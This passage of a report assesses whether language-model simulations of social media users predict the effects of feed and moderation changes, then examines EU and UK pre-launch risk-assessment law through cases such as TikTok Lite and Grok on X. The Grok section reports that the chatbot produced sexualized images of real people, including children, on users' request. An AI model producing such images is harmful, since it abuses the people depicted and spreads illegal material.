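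The press drew stronger conclusions than Larooij and Törnberg, who call their findings a starting point for further research. Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, wrote that platforms may be doomed to become breeding grounds for extremism.

### Similar changes on real users

Researchers have tried some of these ideas on real people. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election campaign. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. They also saw less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

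Larooij and Törnberg's simulation could not have forecast the fall in time spent, because the program determined which simulated users were active at each step. They acknowledge that their model leaves out users' experience. A company considering a chronological feed would probably ask about time spent first.

In the simulation, a chronological feed increased partisans' influence, but evidence from Twitter suggests that it would show people less partisan material. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological baseline. The selected tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the Twitter study measured what people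 saw, while the simulation measured who gained followers and reposts. The simulated chronological feed also filled half the timeline with strangers' posts, while Twitter's showed posts from accounts that the user followed.

The unmodified simulation has more support on this point. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) released automated accounts on Twitter that started out following different news sources and otherwise behaved neutrally. Partisan accounts, especially conservative ones, tended to gain more followers. This matches the direction of the 0.11 correlation, but the study observed an existing platform and did not test the effect of changing it.

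A later experiment on X did look at whom people follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from chronological to algorithmic made people use X more and moved some of their opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, and they began to follow conservative activist accounts. Switching from algorithmic to chronological had little effect, and people kept following the activist accounts they had followed under the algorithm.

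This asymmetry limits what an operator can learn from the simulated chronological feed. In the simulation, the network grew under the feed the researchers chose, as it would on a new platform. The users Gauthier and colleagues moved to a chronological feed already followed accounts they had chosen under the algorithm. Even if the simulated fall in inequality is accurate, it may apply to a founder launching a platform but not to a company changing an established feed. The same point weakens the earlier finding about attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains that those experiments could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before it was switched off.

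The closest match in method is a test of bridging. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit, so the researchers didn't need the companies' help. One ranking favoured bridging posts, which it scored with the same Google software that Larooij and Törnberg used.

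Favouring bridging posts did not significantly reduce hostility towards the other party. A ranking that also moved toxic posts down significantly reduced it, by 0.042 standard deviations, as did adding news from a balanced set of outlets, by 0.044. Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Bridging therefore had at most a small effect on both simulated and real users, but the simulation counted follows, while the study of real users asked about their feelings.

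None of the six simulated changes targeted hostile posts, although the field evidence best supports that kind of change. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues on 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. They used a similar extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes lower in users' feeds. After ten days, the gap in feelings had narrowed by about 2 degrees, according to Stray and colleagues.

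| Change and measure | Simulated users | Real users | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, time spent | Not modelled | Fell on Facebook and Instagram | Impossible |
| Chronological feed, inequality of followers | Fell sharply | Not measured in these experiments | Impossible |
| Chronological feed, partisan voices | More influence | Fewer partisan tweets in the feed | Opposite direction, different measures |
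| Bridging posts, division between parties | Slightly less separation | No significant change in hostility | Both small, different measures |
| Less one-sided feed | Little change in who follows whom | No change in attitudes on Facebook | Both small, different measures |

Simulations and field experiments are hard to compare because they differ in scale as well as in what they measure. A field experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people on a platform with millions of others, whose behaviour stays much the same. A simulation changes everyone's feed, so popular accounts can lose their audience and writers can respond to new incentives. Stray and colleagues expect such indirect effects to make their rankings work better if a platform adopted them, but their experiment could not measure this. Simulation is most attractive for studying these effects, but its predictions about them are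 the hardest to check. Facebook's 2018 ranking change would give a closer comparison because it applied to everyone, although it had no control group.

### Simulated moderation and simulated policy

A founder is more likely to be choosing how to respond to abuse than how to rank a feed. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti compared several responses. They gave 30 simulated users personality profiles and had a language model without the usual restrictions on offensive text write a post or comment for each user at each of 50 steps. When they replayed the simulation with moderation, the program responded to any post or comment above a set level of toxicity by either placing a moderator's message in the user's memory or counting the offence towards a ban.

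A standard warning had little effect, changing total toxicity by between −6% and +5% across five runs. A message that the model wrote for the individual user reduced toxicity by 8% to 11% in four runs but not in the fifth. Three of those four reductions are statistically significant only by a lenient test. Telling the model to be especially kind or stern made the personal messages less effective on average.

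Banning users after their second offence cut total toxicity by about half, but it also removed 45% of all posts and comments. The average post that remained was only a little less toxic than before. The researchers note that the ban was hardly better than a random choice at separating toxic posts from harmless ones.

They compared the unmoderated conversations with real data. On Reddit, people with less agreeable personalities write more toxic comments. The simulated users did too, although the correlation was stronger among them (−0.32, against −0.18 on Reddit). They had chosen the wording of their instructions partly because it produced a realistic spread of toxicity. They did not compare any effect of moderation with a real outcome, and they say this is still needed. Such a comparison might have been possible, since they cite a field experiment in which empathetic replies reduced racist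 posts.

Real moderation may work differently. The simulated moderator knew each user's personality and background, which a real moderator would not. The warning also became part of the text the model used to generate the user's next comment, much as SimReddit puts its rules in each member's description. Banned users in the simulation could not open another account.

*PolicySim*, which trains simulated users on real posts and then searches for the best policy, reports larger effects. With a policy chosen to get people with opposing views on abortion law to interact, the share of interactions between opponents rose from 4% to 56%, and average toxicity fell by about 30%. With a policy chosen to limit a false claim about gun registration, 24% of users ended up misinformed, compared with 40% without the policy.

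The first policy was meant to bring opponents together, but it also shifted users' average position towards supporting abortion restrictions, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. On a scale from −1 (against restricting abortion) to +1 (in favour), the average moved from 0.01 to 0.38. The paper says that opinions became less spread out and takes this as a sign of greater diversity, but its figures show the spread almost unchanged, at 0.48 compared with 0.47.

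The researchers checked some of their simulated users' behavior against real Twitter data. The simulated users chose the same kind of action as the real person, such as posting or reposting, 66% of the time, compared with 36% for random choices. The researchers compared the simulated movement of opinion after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* only with the trajectory they expected, not with polls. They did not test either policy on real people.

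The sample of Twitter users was also unusually disconnected. It had only 302 follow links among 924 people, so at least a third had no link to anyone else in the sample. The recommendation system would therefore have controlled most of what users saw. On an ordinary platform, people also see posts from the accounts they follow, so a change to the recommendations would probably have less effect.

### Known patterns and new predictions

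Most of the evidence for these simulations is that they reproduce something researchers already knew, such as political separation, a few accounts having most of the followers, or the result of a published experiment. This is weaker evidence than correctly predicting an unknown result, partly because the language model's training data may include the answer. The Facebook voting experiment was famous long before OpenAI trained GPT-4.1, the model family that Shirani and Bayati used. Their simulated users may have responded more to the message about friends because the finding was in the training data. Researchers can also adjust a simulation until it matches a known result, which they can't do with an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

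The same pattern can also have several causes. A few accounts may have most of a platform's followers because the feed keeps showing popular accounts to everyone, or because people like following celebrities and would find them under any feed. Simulations built on either assumption would match the platform equally well. But switching to a chronological feed would spread followers much more evenly in the first case and change little in the second. So a simulation that matches the platform as it is now will not necessarily predict the effect of a design change correctly.

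Li and colleagues propose publishing the simulation's predictions and then running the experiment on people. They have published one prediction, that showing news under a celebrity's name modestly increases engagement with it. A fuller test would cover perhaps a dozen changes, including some that researchers expect to fail. Before the experiments, researchers would record the simulation's predictions for the direction, size and rank of each effect. They would then compare its accuracy with that of a few experienced moderators and of someone who always predicts no change.

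For the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, a common-sense guess would have been that they would all reduce hostility slightly and also reduce the time people spent on the platforms. That guess would have been right about hostility, though for most of the rankings the reduction was too small to be statistically significant on its own. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but it rose by 0.32 on X. A simulation that predicted the rise on X would have done better than common sense.

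The same experiment shows how hard it is to check whether a simulation has put design options in the right order. Stray and colleagues had more than 1,300 people using each feed ranking and still could not tell statistically whether moving toxic posts down improved on favouring bridging posts alone. When real experiments cannot distinguish two designs, they cannot show whether a simulation ordered them correctly.

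Better models may improve the forecasts, since all the simulations described here used models that are small or now old. But newer models are harder to test against past experiments, because the training data of a model trained in late 2026 probably includes the results. A fair test of the newest models requires experiments that nobody has yet run or reported.

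## Would a warning change the launch? Law and company practice

Even an accurate forecast has no effect unless someone delays the launch or changes the feature. An operator may do this by choice or because the law requires it. The European Union and the United Kingdom now require some platforms to complete a *risk assessment*, a written examination of the harms a service or feature could cause, before they release certain changes.

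### What platforms must assess before a release

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the Digital Services Act, applies its risk duties only to very large platforms and search engines, those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design, functioning or use of their services. These risks concern illegal content, fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression, elections and public debate, and harm to children, health and well-being. The assessments are required every year and before the release of features "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

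They must then act on what they find. Article 35, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, calls for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The measures it lists include changing the design, the rules or the moderation, and testing and adapting the feed ranking. But a company can release a feature without permission once it has assessed it and taken the precautions it considers sufficient. The Commission, the EU's executive, can object only afterwards.

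A company that breaks these duties risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It is also liable for damage the breach causes to users, according to the official text published by the Council of the EU (2022). The company must keep supporting documents for three years, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers far more services. It applies to almost any UK-linked service where users can come across other users' posts, including a hobby forum run by one volunteer. Before making a significant change to a service's design or operation, its operator must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, the operator must do the same for content harmful to them. The regulator, Ofcom,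 treats a change as significant if, for example, it affects a large share of users or a vulnerable group.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | At least 45 million monthly EU users | Any size |
| Changes to assess before release | Features likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Significant changes to design or operation |
| Harms covered | Illegal content, rights, elections, health, children | Illegal content, content harmful to children |
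| First assessment | Four months after the Commission designates the platform | Within three months of opening |
| Largest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Neither law requires founders to assess a new platform before it opens. A new service in the EU can grow for years before it reaches the threshold, and one in the UK has three months after opening to complete an assessment. Digg closed about two months after it reopened, so it could have failed before its first assessment was due even if the UK duty had applied from the first day. The founders SimReddit was meant to help would therefore be using it by choice.

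The European duty also depends on the company's own judgement of whether a feature will have a "critical impact", a term the law does not define. If managers decide that it will not, they write no special report, and outsiders may not learn of that decision until something goes wrong.

### Whether a simulation would count as evidence

Neither law mentions simulated users or prescribes an assessment method. Under the recitals of the Digital Services Act (the explanatory passages before its articles), platforms should use the best available information and scientific insight, and test their assumptions with the groups most at risk. Ofcom's guidance lists basic evidence, such as user complaints and past incidents, and additional evidence that larger or riskier services should gather, such as product tests and independent experts' views.

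A simulation could reasonably count as a product test. On its own it probably wouldn't be enough in the EU, because it would involve simulated members of a vulnerable group rather than real ones. Park and colleagues also wanted designers to use simulations alongside work with future members.

Simulations would also be much better evidence for some conclusions than for others. If a simulated user uses a new feature to stalk someone, and staff agree that a real person could do the same, the company has good reason to add stalking to its assessment. But Article 34 requires companies to consider the severity and probability of each risk, and simulations are poor at estimating how often something will happen. A company that found no stalking in 1,000 simulated runs would have little reason to rate the risk as low, although it would probably be most tempted to use the results that way.

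### TikTok Lite

The Commission has used the duty to assess before release against a finished product, TikTok Lite. TikTok launched this separate version of its video app in France and Spain in April 2024. The new app's rewards programme gave users points for tasks such as watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and users could exchange the points for vouchers.

On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme across the EU while it investigated. It was concerned that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had no effective way of checking ages. TikTok replied that under-18s could not use the rewards and that it capped the points users could earn each day by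 watching videos. TikTok itself suspended the programme on 24 April.

On 5 August 2024, TikTok promised to withdraw the TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). The Commission made both promises legally binding, so breaking either would immediately breach the Digital Services Act and could lead to a fine. It then closed the case, 105 days after opening it. IPJoin's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* notes that this was the first case the Commission had closed under the Act. TikTok told reporters it was pleased to have reached an amicable outcome, according to Fortune (2024).

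The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024) states as fact that TikTok had failed to assess the programme and send a report before launch. The Commission never ruled on this, because its decision of 5 August accepted TikTok's promises without finding that the company had broken the law. It also didn't have to be established that the rewards were addictive, which could have taken years. The case probably moved quickly because a missing document is much easier to prove than a harm.

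The case is weaker evidence about how an assessment affects a launch. A careful assessment might have led TikTok to drop the programme, or to add a few precautions and release it on the same day. TikTok also lost fairly little by giving up the rewards, since it had introduced them in only two EU countries and could keep its main app unchanged.

### Grok on X

Grok is an AI chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. Some of the people in the photographs were children. In January 2026, after an international outcry, X restricted the feature.

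Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that number from a sample of Grok's images, so it is too uncertain to justify "at least", though even a much lower number would be serious.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including the spread of illegal images, gender-based violence and damage to people's well-being. As with TikTok Lite, the Commission is also examining whether X carried out a special assessment and submitted it before release.

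At the same time, the Commission widened the investigation of X's feed ranking that it had opened in December 2023 to include X's planned switch to a ranking system run by Grok. Mann (2026) writes in *EC probes Grok, X* that the Commission can request more information, carry out inspections, order temporary measures, accept promises from X or decide that X broke the law. Opening the case does not mean that it has reached a decision.

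By 3 December 2026, more than ten months later, it had not announced a decision. Vergnolle, a French legal scholar, found that none of X's three published annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk. X (2025) also concluded that its controls reduced most risks to a low or medium level.

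Much of the legal argument may be about whether those reports had to cover Grok at all. Article 34 covers a platform's service and its "related systems". Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok and argues that it is either part of X or related to it, so X should have included it. X could answer that people also use Grok outside the platform, though these images spread on X itself. Grok also gained abilities on X in stages, first producing text, then pictures, then edits of users' photographs, so the two sides may disagree about which release needed its own assessment.

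Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. If the reports are right, X could have seen this warning sign without any simulation. People had also been making fake nude pictures with other AI tools for years, so a simulation would have added little beyond examples of misuse the company already had reason to expect.

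In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act, partly because the paid blue checks were deceptive and could expose users to scams. Twitter's own staff had warned about impersonation three years earlier. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X. This legal and political pressure may affect the outcome, though the Commission said it was ready to defend its position. Even if the Commission wins, a company deciding whether to release a feature may reasonably expect any penalty to be years away.

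### How companies review their own launches

Large companies had internal reviews before these laws, sometimes because of earlier failures. After Google Buzz, the FTC made Google set up a privacy programme with regular outside audits. The agency's 2019 settlement with Facebook, which included a $5 billion penalty, required the company to review the privacy effects of every new or changed product before release and document its decisions.

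In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including risks to young people and the spread of violent content.

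Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. It said the purpose was to make decisions faster. That October it cut jobs in its risk department, saying that automated checks had replaced many manual reviews.

Both accounts could be right, because 90% of Meta's changes may well be minor. Meta's engineers make too many changes for people to examine each one closely, and software might catch known problems more consistently than people would. How the company sorts the minor changes from the serious ones matters more. If the sorting depends on the product team's answers, the team will not describe a danger it has not thought of. Buzz's developers could have answered honestly that their product helped people find friends, and a reviewer who read only that might have approved it.

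A company can also identify a risk and do little to reduce it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which often use fake endorsements by famous people. According to the Commission, Meta named this risk in each of its first four annual assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged. The Commission thinks Meta could, among other things, verify advertisers and make it easier to report scams in bulk. These findings are preliminary, and Meta has the right to reply.

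### TikTok's tests of safety features

Companies sometimes test whether safety features make people use their products less. In 2021 TikTok began an experiment that withheld a new safety feature from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people. It wanted to know whether the feature reduced the time people spent on the app, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). The group without the feature included a teenage boy who later died by suicide. The experiment became public in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a sealed document.

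In October a judge unsealed further allegations in a lawsuit against TikTok by New York's attorney general, Letitia James. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes tests in 2023 of Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations, for example to escape harmful videos. According to the lawsuit, some users who switched it on got a version that did nothing, but believed their feeds had changed. TikTok allegedly repeated the test on thousands of users, including children, and compared the groups' time on the app and the effect on advertising revenue.

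The lawsuit also quotes a TikTok product manager who objected in an internal chat that the feature was about openness and control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". The company ran the tests anyway. This would be another case of managers overruling a staff warning, although the public knows only the part of the conversation that New York chose to quote.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. It said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world. In a court filing, it accepted that part of its traffic may keep "the original experience" during a test, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. This defends the 2021 experiment better than the placebo tests, because any A/B test leaves some people without the change, and nobody knows for certain that the change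 helps until the results are in. But the users in the placebo groups had asked for a particular protection and, if the allegations are true, TikTok misled them into thinking they had it.

Placebos can be sensible in medicine, where patients agree beforehand that they may receive one. Comparing Algo Refresh with a placebo could have shown whether it reduced users' exposure to harmful videos or only made them feel better. But the comparisons described in the lawsuit concerned time and revenue. If those were the main measurements, evidence that the tool worked well could have counted against releasing it.

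TikTok could not easily have run this test on simulated users, although that would have avoided testing on real people. It wanted to know how much less time people would spend on the app, and simulations often set their users' activity in advance instead of predicting it.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a company plans 20 new features in a year, two of which would cause serious harm. It tests each one before launch with a simulation or a panel of experienced moderators. The test catches 80% of the harmful features and clears 80% of the harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for any method of reviewing platform features.

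| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| No warning | 0.4 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| Total | 2 | 18 | 20 |

These are averages over many such years. A test that sounds fairly accurate gives more than twice as many false warnings as true ones, because there are nine times as many harmless features to be wrong about. The chance that a warning is right is

*q* = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

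Here *p* is the share of features that are harmful (0.1), *a* is the share of harmful features that the test catches (0.8) and *b* is the share of harmless features that it clears (0.8). About 31% of the test's warnings would be correct (0.08 / 0.26). If only one feature in 100 were harmful, about 4% of the warnings would be correct.

A warning that is probably wrong may still be worth acting on. Suppose that delaying any feature costs the company the same amount, *C*, and that delaying a harmful one gives staff time to prevent all of its harm, *H*. Delaying the 5.2 features with warnings prevents harm from 1.6 of them, so it is worthwhile if *H* is more than 5.2 / 1.6, or 3.25, times *C*. Delaying the other 14.8 as well would prevent harm from only 0.4 more, which is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 37 times *C*. Between these two values, the company should delay the features that drew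 a warning and release the rest. Below 3.25 it should release every feature, and above 37 it should delay every feature, whatever the test result.

A more accurate test might not persuade a company to delay a launch if the company expects to pay for only part of the harm. Say that a delay costs $1 million, a harmful feature would do $10 million of damage and the company expects to pay for a tenth of it. Even a warning certain to be right would save the company at most $1 million, the same as the cost of the delay.

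The calculation includes only delay as a response to a warning, but there are often cheaper ones. The company could retest the features that drew warnings. A second test with the same accuracy, and errors independent of the first, would leave 1.28 true warnings and 0.72 false ones, so 64% of the remaining warnings would be right. But the two tests together would miss 0.72 harmful features instead of 0.4. Running the same simulation twice would work much less well, because a model that missed a harm once would probably miss it again. Testers who know the kind of abuse in question would make a better second check.

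A specific warning can also suggest a fix that costs much less than a long delay, such as the protections Twitter later added to paid verification. An operator told only that a feature "could be abused" can do little except delay the launch or go ahead.

### The case for compulsory testing

An assessment written before launch records what the company expected while the outcome was still unknown. This would partly answer the objection that warnings only look clear in hindsight. It would also give regulators some of the evidence they need to learn how often companies ignore good advice, especially if the records included features that turned out harmless.

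A duty to assess also changes the consequences of keeping quiet. A company that worries about a jury reading its internal warnings has a reason not to write them down. Under the European law, having no assessment is itself a possible breach, as TikTok found within days. Managers would still have an incentive to write a reassuring assessment, but one that reassures about an obvious danger is awkward to defend later.

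A company loses less by holding back a feature if the rules make its rivals hold theirs back too. One provision of Meta's settlement with American states over young people's safety reflects this concern about competition. Claims Journal reported that $5.3 billion of the money Meta is to pay over the next decade depends on whether TikTok and Snap commit to similar platform changes and make comparable payments.

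### The case against

Companies can publish the required risk assessments without dealing with the risks. X's yearly assessments left out Grok, and if the Commission is right about Meta, four assessments in a row changed little about scam advertisements. The company usually chooses which risks to examine and how to rate them, and it employs the people who write the report. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* reported that the first official overview of these risks, which drew on data from the platforms, found that the platforms generally managed them effectively. The Commission has since issued preliminary findings against several of the same companies, including one, announced in its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, about a feed that can draw users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos.

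These cases suggest that requiring a company to write an assessment achieves little unless somebody outside the company reads it critically and can act on it. They don't show that assessments are useless. An assessment that prevented a harm would leave no case to investigate, and the Commission could compare Meta's four reports only because Meta had to write them.

Small operators would find the work harder. Meta can spread the cost of a risk department over billions of users, but a volunteer who runs a forum for 200 people would have to do the work in their spare time. In December 2024 the operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced plans to close it because of the burden and personal liability the Online Safety Act would bring. Ofcom says it expects less from small, low-risk services, but volunteers still have to read the guidance to find out what applies to them. If operators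 had to simulate every change, they would also have to pay for computing and know how to interpret the results.

The EU avoids this problem by exempting platforms below its threshold, but that also exempts a new service when its founders know least about it. A lighter duty could fall between the two approaches. For example, a founder might have to write a page before launch listing the likeliest abuses, who would handle reports and which feature she could switch off if things went badly. The founder of a forum could do that in an afternoon, with or without a simulation.

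Compulsory testing could also stop good features. In the example above, a rule against launching any feature after a warning would hold up 3.6 harmless features a year to stop 1.6 harmful ones. Some of the harmless ones might be protections, as Twitter's Birdwatch was. If the law required tests with real people, some of those people would go without a new protection while the company measured its effect.

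A company can keep running simulations until it gets the answer it wants. If a single simulation catches a harmful feature 80% of the time, and a company runs five whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses the harm is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The company could then submit only that one. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers may sincerely blame an alarming result on a bad setup and change it, while nobody re-examines a reassuring result. Ye and colleagues found that the layout of a persona can change how agents behave, which suggests that there would be plenty of settings to adjust.

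Regulators could reduce this risk by asking companies to commit in advance to a model, a set of personas and a number of runs, and to submit every result. They could also run a simulation themselves or have outside researchers do it, though perhaps only the company has the code and data to make it realistic. Under the Digital Services Act, an independent auditor already checks compliance, but the platform selects and pays the auditor. An auditor could confirm that a company had reported all its runs, but would find it much harder to judge whether the simulated users behaved like the people who would use the feature.
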